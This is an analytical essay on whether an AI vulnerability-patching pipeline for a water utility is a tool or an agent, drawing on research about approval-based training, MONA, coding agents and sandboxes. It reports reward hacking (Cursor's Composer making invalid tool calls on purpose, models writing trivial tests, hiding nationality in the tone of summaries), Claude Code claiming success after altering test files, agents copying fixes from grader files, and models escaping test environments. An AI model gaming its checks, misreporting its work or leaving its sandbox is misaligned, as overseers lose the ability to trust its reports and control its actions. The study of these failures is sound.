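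Bengio and colleagues argued that a goal-directed system needs persistent state to keep track of what it values. In the three-day case, the utility's instruction does that. Frozen weights could do it too, because a model that acquired an aim in training would start every job with it, even if the utility erased the notes each time. Erasing state makes it harder to carry out a plan that spans several jobs, though the codebase could still carry information from one job to the next.

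A spam filter that learns for years is the opposite case. Each time a user marks a message as junk, the filter updates its estimate of which words suggest spam. It would fail the stationarity test, because it might block an email this year that it would have let through last year. Its earlier outputs also influence its later ones, since users rarely open the junk folder to correct a mistake. Yet few people would call it an agent. It decides about each message separately and never takes one step to prepare for another. Foster likewise notes that ordinary long-running services persist, and that none of the properties he attributes to agents is new on its own. Under Wang's rule, the answer would depend on whether the filter moves messages between folders itself, which counts as access to an environment, or only returns a score for the mail server to act on.

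The filter also learns from a fairly harmless signal. Users label messages, and it gets better at predicting those labels. If its developers instead rewarded it for receiving few complaints, it might learn to hide bills and parking fines, because people don't complain about messages they never see. It would have the same amount of memory, but it would be learning to influence its users' reactions.

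### Training on approval

The utility's vendor would face the same choice if it trained the patch generator on engineers' decisions. The code editor Cursor already trains on decisions of this kind. Its Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, and the developer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

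0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 per cent. Reinforcement learning pushes it in that direction by adjusting the weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. The new model, trained with a more elaborate reward, made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If developers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

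That is a good result for an editor, but *p* is the chance that a person accepts the output, which may differ from the chance that it is correct. Suppose the vendor used the same reward for security patches. If engineers approved a superficial guard 60 per cent of the time, it would earn 0.35 on average. If they approved a correct but sprawling repair 20 per cent of the time, it would earn −0.05, so the model would learn to propose nothing rather than that repair.

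Models do find gaps in how they are scored. Cursor also trains Composer, its larger coding model, on users' responses, and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

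Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with live users than in a simulation, because people with work to do will object. That is plausible when an edit visibly fails. But an incomplete security patch can work normally for years, until somebody attacks the server by a route the patch left open.

Notes can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues gave seven leading models of the time a history of past actions with the feedback on each, then a new request. In one case, a medical assistant told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply because reassurance had scored well in its history. Across 40 such cases, top models repeated what had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never did so without the history. Shao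 and colleagues wrote these histories by hand, so the figure measures how easily notes can mislead a model more than how often this happens in practice. The utility's record of rejected patches is the same kind of history. If engineers tend to reject long patches, the system may learn to write short ones even when a bug needs a long one.

### MONA

The training method MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) addresses a more elaborate version of this problem, in which a model uses one step to make a later step easier to score well on. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking.

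Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action that maximises its reward now plus all the rewards it can expect afterwards. If an early action helps the model to fool a later check, training reinforces the early action too. MONA trains each action only on

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The optimization is short-sighted, but the approval looks ahead. The model can still learn to take steps that pay off later, provided that the overseer could see in advance why they were worthwhile.

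One of the experiments resembles a pipeline in which the proposer writes its own test bench. A small Gemini model received a programming problem in plain English and wrote test cases for it. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The Gemini model then wrote a program and earned a reward for each of its own tests that the program passed.

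With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, such as a set of tests that all had the same answer, so its programs could pass without solving the problem. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used exactly the same rewards at each step, but the reward for the program no longer influenced how the model learned to write tests. The model earned less measured reward and wrote programs that did better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues had to instruct the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good for training to show much improvement.

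The utility's fixed bench already rules out that trick, but others are still possible when the model seeks approval across jobs. For instance, a patch might silence a noisy warning, so that engineers ask fewer questions about the next five patches. Training credits the first patch for those later approvals if the vendor rewards the total over a month, but not if it rewards each patch only for its own approval. This choice of reward matters more to the utility's safety case than whether the system has a memory, because it determines whether training encourages the model to use one job to influence another.

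The approval must also come from a prediction rather than from what later happens. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, although revealing it would have improved the model's score on the final decision. Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the decision and used the resulting score as the approval. The trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though its own optimization was short-sighted. An engineer who judges a patch before installing it gives the safer kind of approval, while a score based on the next month's outages would be closer to the kind that brought the cheating back.

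Engineers can't judge enough patches to train a large model, so a vendor would probably train a second model to predict their decisions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this approach in a small grid game from the original MONA study. The player should push one box into a hole, but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the published reference results, ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5 per cent of runs, while MONA with exact approval produced no cheating and led to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. With predicted approval, Heath's best version never cheated either, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9 per cent of runs. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original study, so it may have needed more training.

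MONA does not address cheating within a single step. A model trained with it still has an incentive to impress whoever gives the approval, and it can do so with a patch that merely looks tidy, without relying on an earlier job. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because the model won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand, and they do not recommend it for current systems. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. In the three-day job, someone would have to judge the network map and the diagnostic program separately, before knowing whether either led to a working patch.

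## Who chooses the intermediate steps

Judging each step separately is easiest when the overseer knows the steps in advance. In the baseline pipeline, the utility's engineers know them because they wrote the procedure. When the utility asks only for a secure server and leaves the rest to the system, nobody can list the steps at the start.

A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a system pursues because it helps to reach the assigned goal. It differs from a mere step in how the system responds when something goes wrong. A script that runs a code analyser before every patch will run it even for bugs the analyser cannot help with. By contrast, a system trying to find the source of an incorrect length value in a program will try another method if the analyser fails, and will stop looking once it has found the source.

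Engineers can write the steps in advance, let the model choose them from a fixed menu, or leave the model to invent them.

### From crash report to patch

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares these arrangements on 19 Java vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. Applied to the utility's login server, each of its designs would start from the same crash report, which names the function that wrote past the end of its block of memory, and end with a candidate patch for the test bench.

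If engineers write the steps, a script extracts the function names from the crash report, fetches their source code and pastes it into a prompt template. The model returns corrected functions in a set format. The script applies them to a copy of the program and runs the test bench on it. After a failure, the script adds the log to the prompt and calls the model again. The model does not choose which code it sees. If the server miscalculates the length in a file that the crash report doesn't mention, the script may never fetch that file, and the model can do little except add a guard where the crash happened.

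With a menu of permitted actions, the model picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. The menu that Xu and colleagues built lets it read source code, find every reference to a name, apply or undo an edit, and run the tests. The model can read the login function, notice that the length arrives from elsewhere, search for references to it and find the right file. The menu restricts the model's actions, but the model can still combine them to pursue an aim that no engineer wrote down, such as finding out where the length comes from.

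A model that invents its steps needs more general tools, especially a command line. Xu and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which kept a to-do list and wrote its own scripts to search the code. On the login server, such a system might write a program that logs every length the server computes, or build a cut-down copy of the server to make the crash easier to study. Claude Code also has a menu, with entries for reading a file, editing a file and running a command. But the last entry lets it run any program the model can write, so the menu restricts it very little. An auditor therefore learns more by asking how general the tools are than by counting them.

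### Workflows and agents

Engineers usually state this distinction using the definitions in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang published in December 2024. In a workflow, prewritten code determines how models and tools run, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, where nobody can predict the number of steps. They warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

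By this test the script is a workflow, while the menu and command-line versions are both agents. Trying again after a failure is not enough to make a system an agent, because in Schluntz and Zhang's classification a loop in which one model writes and another criticises is a workflow. CodeMender's exchange with its judge resembles that loop. Schluntz and Zhang's workflows also include systems in which a central model divides a task into subtasks that nobody defined in advance, although such systems fit their description of an agent about as well.

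Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a 2026 feature that makes the distinction between predefined and model-chosen steps even less clear. The model writes a script that assigns work to tens or hundreds of subagents, and ordinary software runs it. Once the script starts, the plan is a predefined code path, but the model may have written it a minute earlier for that one job. Anthropic's documentation now distinguishes its methods by "who holds the plan", which is either the model, deciding turn by turn, or the script. The subagents still choose their own steps within the work the script assigns.

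Users can read such a script before it runs and save a good one as a command that repeats the same procedure. If the utility's engineers read and saved a script for repairing memory errors, people would have settled its steps in advance, even though a model drafted them. Other settings remove that control. One lets the model decide when a task needs a script, and the approval prompt never appears when no user is present. The word "workflow" on the product page therefore no longer shows whether a person settled the steps before the job began, which is what the utility needs to know.

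### Why developers let the model choose

Gwern's essay on why tools turn into agents gives two reasons for developers to make that change. The first is economic, since people are slow and a process that waits for them can only get so much faster. The second, which concerns subgoals directly, is that choosing actions makes a system better at finding answers, even if it never acts on the outside world.

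Statisticians who examine a trial's results as they arrive can often stop it after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. Gwern argues that, similarly, a network that can choose which part of its input to study, how long to keep computing or which examples to learn from will outperform one that can't. Somebody who wants only a better tool therefore has a reason to build in more agency, and an approval step doesn't discourage this because all these choices come before it.

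Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool. An agent that has learned when acting doesn't help can always just answer the question instead.

Most of Gwern's examples are neural networks from the 2010s. The results from Xu and colleagues are a more recent test of the argument. The table shows how many of the 19 vulnerabilities each design repaired.

| Design | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With GPT-5 |
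|---|---|---|
| Steps written in advance | 10 | 12 |
| One agent with a fixed menu | 13 | 12 |
| Several specialised agents | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Code, with a command line | 16 | Not run |

With Sonnet 4.5, the single-agent designs repaired more bugs as their freedom increased. With GPT-5, the menu made no difference, and Sonnet 4.5 repaired fewer bugs when the work was divided among specialised agents than it did with the script. A gap of three repairs out of 19 is small, and Claude Code differs from the other designs in its prompts and handling of long sessions as well as its freedom. Claude Code was also expensive, using about 2 to 22 times as many tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) as the script on the nine bugs that both repaired with Sonnet 4.5.

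One of Claude Code's failures counts against the trivial proof. A flaw in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, let an attacker trap it in an endless loop. Claude Code could have run all the supplied attacks, as the script always does, but it made one edit, judged it sufficient and stopped before trying them all. Every other design repaired the flaw with both models. An agent matches a tool only if it chooses its steps well, and Claude Code judged its own work poorly here. It reported success on all 19 bugs, including three where it had broken functional tests or altered the test files.

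Evidence from proof writing supports Gwern more strongly. Yao first ran GPT-5.4 in a fixed loop of five attempts, showing it only its last failed attempt and the errors. It solved 24.6 per cent of the specifications. When it could keep its whole history and choose at each of ten turns whether to search a library of known results or submit a proof, it solved 60.3 per cent. Yao also switched on the model's step-by-step reasoning for the second run, so freedom to choose explains only part of the gain, and these figures don't show how much.

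For some tasks, there is little choice but to let the agent decide the intermediate steps. *CWE-bench* (2026) requires agents to find and repair flaws without being told the type or location of the flaws. A script would have no crash report to start from, but the leading agents still succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks within four attempts.

Even so, developers have kept a good deal of fixed structure. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that PatchAgent repaired over 90 per cent of 178 real vulnerabilities with a single loop of locating, patching and testing. *VulnResolver* (2026) places agents inside a fixed four-stage procedure. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare argues that a general coding agent cannot audit a large codebase alone, because it follows one hypothesis at a time and loses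 track of earlier findings as its context window fills up. Cloudflare's engineers therefore fixed the stages and let agents choose the steps within them. Gwern seems right that such choices gradually enter these systems, but people still lay out the pipelines.

### The Northwestern study

Xu and colleagues counted a repair as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's functional tests, so some of Claude Code's 16 repairs may be superficial. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measures the gap between passing such checks and properly fixing the bug. It uses 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests that maintainers added with each real fix. Those tests record how the maintainers wanted the repaired program to behave.

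A bug in the programming language PHP shows why those tests matter. PHP's range function lists the values between two endpoints, and giving it a number and an empty array made it crash. One plausible patch raises an error whenever the types of the endpoints look wrong. It stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it rejects the number 9.9 paired with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to convert and accept. Only the maintainers' new test catches this error.

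Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models in the study, stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs (90 per cent) but passed the maintainers' tests for only 68 (61 per cent). About a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. Le and colleagues describe progress on the maintainers' tests as slow, but between the oldest model and the newest, the pass rate rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for stopping crashes. The 61 per cent is best read as a lower bound, because a maintainer's test can fail a sound patch that reflects a different reasonable choice.

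Le and colleagues also tested what happens when engineers take over a subgoal. Before an agent can test its patch, it has to work out how to build the program, which is often difficult in C and C++. In one experiment with an older model, they put the build and test instructions in the prompt. The agent then stopped the crash in 23 of the 25 C and C++ cases, up from 18, but passed the maintainers' tests in only 9, up from 7. The instructions helped the agent pass the crash test more than they helped it find good repairs.

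### Looking up the answer

In separate runs with Claude Code, Le and colleagues deliberately recreated leaks to study them, and found agents obtaining the existing fix when they could have worked one out. An agent with web search fetched the real fix from the project's site within its first four actions. Another had the project's full history, found an earlier repair of a related bug and followed it almost line for line. A third could read the grader's files, which included the correct patch, and its edits matched that patch exactly. The main experiments removed the project histories.

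The test was meant to measure repair, but the agents found an easier way to produce a passing patch. This can be read as an instrumental subgoal that nobody assigned. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its examples include an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

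The details of the Northwestern runs favour a more ordinary explanation. Web search was on by default, and the agent that used it cited the page in its final message. The second agent was told in its bug description that an earlier problem had returned, so checking how the maintainers first fixed it was an obvious step. Le and colleagues say a human developer would have done the same. Even the agent that read the grader's files had instructions to consult that directory for build and test information. It exceeded those instructions by copying the answer, but the researchers had left the answer there.

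Looking for an existing fix is a subgoal, but a good engineer would do the same. The water utility would be annoyed if its system ignored a published repair for the login server and wrote a worse one. An agent that kept looking after someone told it to stop, or that hid where its patch came from, would be stronger evidence of a worrying aim. Le and colleagues report neither, but they point out that an agent with a command line could still download the fix when web search is blocked. A researcher could forbid look-ups without blocking command-line downloads and see whether agents download the fix anyway.

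Training could still turn a reasonable habit into a bad one. Developers reuse successful runs as training data, and a run that copies the answer looks like a success. Le and colleagues warn that training on such runs reinforces copying. A model that has learned from enough of them might search for a grader's files where nobody has invited it to look. Only the log of its steps would reveal this, because a model can also produce the same patch from memory. Shen and colleagues suspected some agents of reproducing fixes this way before they built PatchBench.

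### Subgoals that stay in the sandbox

Suppose the utility's system generates its own steps but never leaves the sandbox, keeps no data between jobs and still sends its patch to the same engineer.

The argument for calling the system an agent is that it directs its own work. It decides what it needs to find out, picks a method and changes the plan when the method fails. It would meet Wang's rule, under which autonomous goal-directed control is enough, even without access to an environment. Similarly, a mathematician who works in a locked room and passes proofs under the door is an agent even before anyone publishes them.

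Self-direction of this kind already goes quite far. At Cloudflare, one agent invents categories of attack to suit each codebase. Agents that find something suspicious outside their assignment can start a sibling agent to investigate it, and these siblings account for about 9 per cent of all tasks. Agents can also request things they need by adding them to a wishlist, which they have done 25,472 times. One asked for a virtual machine running a different operating system to confirm an attack. Seeking resources is a standard example of a worrying subgoal, though these agents mostly have to wait for a person to supply what they request.

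The opposing case is that the system has no goal beyond delivering a candidate. The patching agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) stops as soon as a patch compiles, survives the original attack and passes the existing tests, or after 150 turns. If the engineer rejects the patch, the agent does not respond. Getting the patch accepted is not one of its goals, so it has no reason to influence the engineer.

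Having an end point doesn't settle whether a system is an agent, because a builder's job also ends when the client gets the keys. A stronger version of the objection is that this agent works only towards results in the sandbox, just as a chess program works only towards positions on the board. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post, attributes limited agency to a chess program and full agency only to systems that have long-range goals and make new plans to achieve them.

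Whether a patching system's aims stop at the sandbox depends on its training and on what the utility asks for. A request to "make the server secure", unlike one to "pass the tests", is about a result outside the sandbox. The utility could check how far the system's aims extend by mentioning something that matters only after delivery. It could say that the live server has much less memory than the sandbox, when the tests don't measure memory use. A system that aimed only to pass the tests would have no reason to write a patch that uses less memory.

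Most engineers would prefer the system that did write one. The PHP patch that rejected valid calls is an example of a repair that satisfies only the tests at hand. But a system that plans for what happens after delivery could also take into account that its patch achieves nothing unless the engineer approves it, which would give it a reason to influence the engineer.

As with CodeMender, Franklin and Graesser's view gives the fairest description. A system that chooses its own subgoals is an agent in its sandbox, but that alone does not make it an agent on the live server. It does change what the utility has to check. An auditor can read a fixed script once, and can examine each tool on a short list. If the model invents its steps, the auditor has to rely on the sandbox's restrictions and on logs of what the system did. Useful subgoals, as well as harmful ones, can require access outside the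 sandbox. To map the utility's network, for example, the system has to send traffic to live machines.

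## When proposing and testing already act on the world

A network scan sends traffic that every machine it reaches has to process, and some older industrial controllers crash when they receive traffic they don't expect. A system that maps the utility's network has therefore acted on live equipment before it proposes a patch. Karnofsky allowed a tool to take a few simple actions known to be safe, and whether a scan is one of them depends on which machines it reaches.

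A command's name does not reliably show whether it changes anything outside the system's own computation. The same upload command can save a draft on a private branch or, if the utility's servers install whatever reaches the main branch, change the live login server within minutes. It is safer to judge an output by tracing everything it causes before a person next makes a decision.

### From printed text to blocked traffic

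The table lists things a system might do about the malformed login request, roughly from least to most direct. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or decline, and merging adds the change to the project's main copy.

| Action | What changes | Can anyone undo it? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing a patch | What the engineer knows | The engineer can delete the file but not unread it | The engineer, by ignoring it |
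| Running the patch in a sandbox | Computing time used, and files inside the sandbox | Yes, by resetting the sandbox, if the isolation holds | The operator, by ending the run |
| Opening a pull request | The maintainers' workload and, in a public project, who knows about the flaw | Closing the request does not make the flaw secret again | Whoever controls the account, but only beforehand |
| Merging the patch | The code that everyone downstream will receive | A later change can reverse it, but not in copies people have already downloaded | A maintainer, until the next release |
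| Installing it on the live server | Whether and how technicians can log in | Yes, if the old version is at hand, but not the hours lost | The engineer on call, once someone notices a problem |
| Blocking traffic in real time | Which messages arrive | An engineer can lift the block, but a message may be lost or late | Nobody, for a single message; an engineer can turn the filter off |

A less direct action can be harder to reverse. An engineer can undo a bad installation in ten minutes if the old version is still available. But if the login server is open-source, a public pull request that fixes the overflow also shows attackers where the flaw is while other utilities are still running the faulty version. A system that opens such a request without approval determines when the flaw becomes public, even if the maintainers never use its code.

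Blocking traffic is different because a filter has milliseconds to decide whether a message is an attack, so an engineer can approve the filter's rules in advance but not each decision. If the filter blocks a pump's alarm as an attack, removing the rule the next morning won't deliver the alarm in time.

The word "actuation" is more useful if it covers only effects that follow without a further human decision. Printed text can also do harm, as it did to the patient in Yudkowsky's example, but if informing a reader counted as actuation, every program that displays information would qualify.

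### Thermostats and fuses

By Karnofsky's test, automatic installation is enough to make the utility's pipeline an agent. That is hard to accept, because a simpler device like a fuse also cuts off the power to a house without human approval, and nobody calls a fuse an agent.

A thermostat is a closer case because it also senses the temperature its heating produces. Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent, while Kenton and colleagues do not. Nobody disputes that the thermostat controls the heater directly, so they must disagree about something other than actuation.

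Like the fuse, an installation script responds to a trigger, in this case a pass from the bench, and doesn't check what happens to the server afterwards. Adding one to the baseline lets a bad patch do harm sooner but doesn't give the model a new aim.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats direct action as only one part of agency. In this account, a system shows agency when it pursues assigned goals without explicit instructions on how to do so, acts on its environment "independently of human mediation" and adapts to unforeseen circumstances. Automatic installation lets the baseline act without a human in between, but doesn't make it better able to adapt.

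### A controller behind a shield

A system can be an agent even if a fixed check screens its commands, just as it can act directly on the world without being one. For example, engineers sometimes let a learned controller operate machinery through a runtime shield, a small program that passes on only the commands that meet a fixed safety condition and replaces the others with safe ones.

The water utility might use one for a pump that fills a storage tank. A neural network, trained in simulation to keep electricity bills low, chooses how much water to pump in each minute. The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, and the water must stay between 1 and 4 metres deep. The network can ask for any volume *u* from 0 to 20 cubic metres, while customers draw a volume *d*, which varies but never exceeds 10. If the depth is now *h*, in a minute it will be

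*h* + (*u* − *d*)/100.

The shield has to allow for anything the customers might do. The water will be deepest if they draw nothing and shallowest if they draw 10 cubic metres, so the shield accepts *u* only if

*h* + *u*/100 ≤ 4 and *h* + (*u* − 10)/100 ≥ 1.

At a depth of 3.9 metres, for example, pumping in 20 cubic metres could raise the water to 4.1 metres, so the shield rejects that command. The shield's own rule is to pump nothing when the water is deeper than 2.5 metres and 20 cubic metres otherwise. That rule satisfies both conditions at every permitted depth, so the shield always has a safe command. If the tank starts within its limits, it will stay there as long as the sensor is accurate, the pump works as commanded and customers never draw more than the assumed maximum.

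Every command to the pump must pass this check, which the network can't alter. Yet the system acts on the water supply 1,440 times a day without anyone approving a command. Each choice can depend on the water depth that earlier choices produced, so the network may learn to fill the tank at night, when power is cheap, and let it run down during the day. That is control in Demski's sense, and Franklin and Graesser would readily call the system an agent.

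The shield also checks only what its conditions cover. The network could switch the pump on and off every other minute until the motor wore out, and every command would pass. A verifier limits which actions a system can take, but it doesn't determine whether the system acts at all. Automatic installation has the same structure, with the test bench as the shield and the login server in place of the pump. However, the baseline acts far less often and gets no feedback on the result.

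Shields can still support a safety case. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the evidence does not support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims as methods mature, including claims about constraints that software enforces while the system runs. A promise that the water will stay between 1 and 4 metres deep is one such claim, and the utility can make it without deciding whether the network is an agent.

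### A patch that is always installed

Acting directly on the world isn't necessary for agency either. Suppose the patch generator can only print text, but the utility has told its engineer to install patches unread whenever they pass the bench. The live server gets the same patches as it would from an installation script, perhaps a few hours later. If the pipeline would be an agent with the script, it would be strange to call it a tool just because a person does the script's job.

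This arrangement doesn't make the baseline an agent, because the model chooses none of its own steps and gets no information about what happened to its patches. A system that plans for what happens after delivery and receives a report each morning on the server's performance would be an agent, because it could pursue an outcome on the live server for months through the engineer. We already count people as agents when they act through others, such as a general whose soldiers fire the guns.

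A system that works through an engineer would not act "independently of human mediation", though Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. The phrase is hard to apply even to their own subject, Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Agent Network is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. A commander who always took the first option would formally mediate the system's actions but exercise no judgment over them.

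The engineer could still refuse to install a patch, which a script can't do. An engineer who has installed two hundred patches without reading them might stop at one that deletes the password file. Whether the engineer stops depends on their habits and instructions, since the software is the same either way.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge had the opposite arrangement, with no person taking part and no live system at the end. In the 2025 final, held by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Each managed its own computing, with $85,000 of cloud services and $50,000 of credit for language models.

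DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results. Between them, the systems found 54 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for such flaws in 11 cases. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152. Axios reported lower rates of 77 and 61 per cent because DARPA had originally counted 70 planted flaws.

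The organisers used copies of real projects rather than live software, and crafted most of the planted flaws by hand. Each system ran in an isolated network from which it could reach only the contest's interface, the language models and the files it needed to build the programs. The finished patches went to that interface for scoring, and no hospital or utility depended on a server that ran them. The real flaws were disclosed separately to the projects' maintainers.

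Within the contest, though, submitting a patch had consequences. A last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one, and inaccurate submissions reduced the score, so the teams wrote rules to balance speed against accuracy. Three of the systems could submit a patch for a flaw they had not triggered, but only after a delay. One waited at least 45 minutes, another waited until half the time had passed, and the third waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. The system from Theori, a security company, had more points than the one from Trail of Bits until accuracy penalties took away 16.3 of them, which gave Trail of Bits second place.

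The lack of human help also had a drawback. The systems that finished second and third both stopped working partway through, and the rules barred their teams from stepping in. Another system produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. In a contest, a crash loses points, but if the utility relied on one of these systems to filter its traffic, a crash could cut off the pumps or leave them unprotected.

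These systems were arguably agents in the contest, since they worked unattended for days towards a score that depended on what they submitted and when. But they did not act on anyone's live server. A utility could let them do so by connecting the submission interface to its installation process, with little change to the systems themselves. Running without people and acting on the world are therefore separate features, though "fully autonomous" can suggest both.

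### Checks that are experiments

The utility can reject a thousand patches on its bench without affecting anyone outside the building. Vaccine designers can't answer their most important questions this way. Someone has to make a protein and measure it to learn whether it binds to its target, and vaccinate people to learn whether a vaccine protects them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes proteins that general-purpose models designed using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, but not every design works. If one in nine binds, for example, a laboratory has to try to make and test about nine designs for each success. The eight failures are probably harmless, but the decision to make each one comes before anyone knows whether it works.

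In a similar Anthropic project, described in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), people chose 16 target proteins and wrote general guidance on how to run a design campaign. Claude worked for 24 or 48 hours at a time. It decided where on each target a protein should bind, ran open-source design programs, scored the candidates and returned 30 ranked designs per target. A person ordered those designs exactly as Claude delivered them, and two outside laboratories made and tested them. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27 per cent) bound their targets. Among the designs Claude ranked first, 49 per cent did.

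In effect, Claude's choices determined which proteins the laboratories would make, so this case closely resembles the patch that is always installed. Claude had no direct control over a laboratory, and people could have declined to place the orders. But the experiment was meant to measure what Claude could do without human input into the designs, so editing the list would have defeated its purpose.

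The design stage also involved more than computation. In the campaigns against 14 targets at once, each model had a budget of $50,000 for rented processors. The operator supplied credentials, a list of permitted network domains, and connections to services including Gmail and Slack. The operator also approved requests for access along the way. Classifying this system by its final output, a list of protein sequences, would overlook that it could spend money and had a connection to an email account.

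*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories, where robots carry out the experiments that software selects and nobody places an order. Testing a proposal in such a laboratory means acting on it. One mobile robot, for example, searched by itself for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive a chemical reaction, while varying ten factors.

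Ding and colleagues argue that a laboratory result is a stronger check than a loop that runs only in software. Getting that stronger check usually requires letting the system act more on the physical world. Testing a candidate treatment on simulated patients puts no one at risk, but the simulation may not behave like a real patient. A clinical trial gives better evidence because volunteers are exposed to the treatment. Physical tests also need interpretation. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

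Software engineers face a milder version of this choice. A sandbox cannot fully reproduce the utility's real network, with its old laptops and unreliable connections. Many companies therefore test a change by installing it on a few live servers first. This can reveal problems that a sandbox misses, but it also changes the live system.

### What "only after approval" covers

When people say a pipeline acts only after approval, they usually mean that it waits for approval before changing the live system. The baseline does wait before installing a patch, but the bench runs a working attack on a copy of the login server before the engineer sees any patch. The attack is harmless only if the copy can't reach anything else. CodeMender depends on the same assumption when it attacks a customer's program to prove that a flaw is real.

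The assumption that testing doesn't affect the outside world can fail. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. An approval step after testing can't prevent this kind of harm, because the harm happens before there is a patch to approve.

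Medicine deals with the problem by requiring approval earlier. Regulators and ethics committees decide whether a clinical trial may begin, long before anyone decides whether to license the vaccine. The utility could do the same by requiring separate permission for any test that touches live machines, including network scans and trial installations, while letting the system act without permission inside the sandbox.

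The safety case could then rest on a narrower claim: that nothing leaves the sandbox before approval except the patch and its test results. An auditor can test this by trying to reach the pumps from inside, and the utility can enforce it with network equipment that the system has no credentials for. The claim would cover both the memoryless patch generator and a system that plans its own work for three days, although the more capable system would need a more demanding test of the sandbox. The safety case for a vaccine pipeline couldn't rest on the same claim once laboratory work had begun. It would have to list the experiments the pipeline may run and name the person who must agree to each kind before it starts.

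## Whether human approval keeps the system a tool

People often call a pipeline a tool because nothing it produces takes effect until a person approves it. They assume that the approval is an informed decision, and conclude that the person acts while the system only advises. On this view, when the water utility's engineer reads three patches and installs one, the engineer, not the model, has changed the login server, just as a medical textbook doesn't treat the patient when a doctor follows it.

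The argument can fail in three ways. An "approval" arrangement may let through changes that nobody has approved, and a person may approve a proposal without understanding it. Even if every approval is informed, a system that only advises may still be an agent, as human advisers are.

### Drexler's open agencies

The best case for the argument is Drexler's open agency model. He contrasts it with the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that has its own goals, makes plans that outsiders may be unable to read, and carries them out. In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts. Generative models write many different proposals, separate critics help select among them, and most are discarded. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, and independent monitoring shows when the plan needs revising.

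This division makes a bad proposal less dangerous because the system that writes it cannot also choose it and carry it out. The proposal must also be explicit enough for other components to act on, which gives critics something to examine. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He thinks imperfectly aligned models could still be useful in these roles because the structure would limit the damage they could do. He recommends this structure for long, complex jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, but accepts that a single agent may be fine for driving a car.

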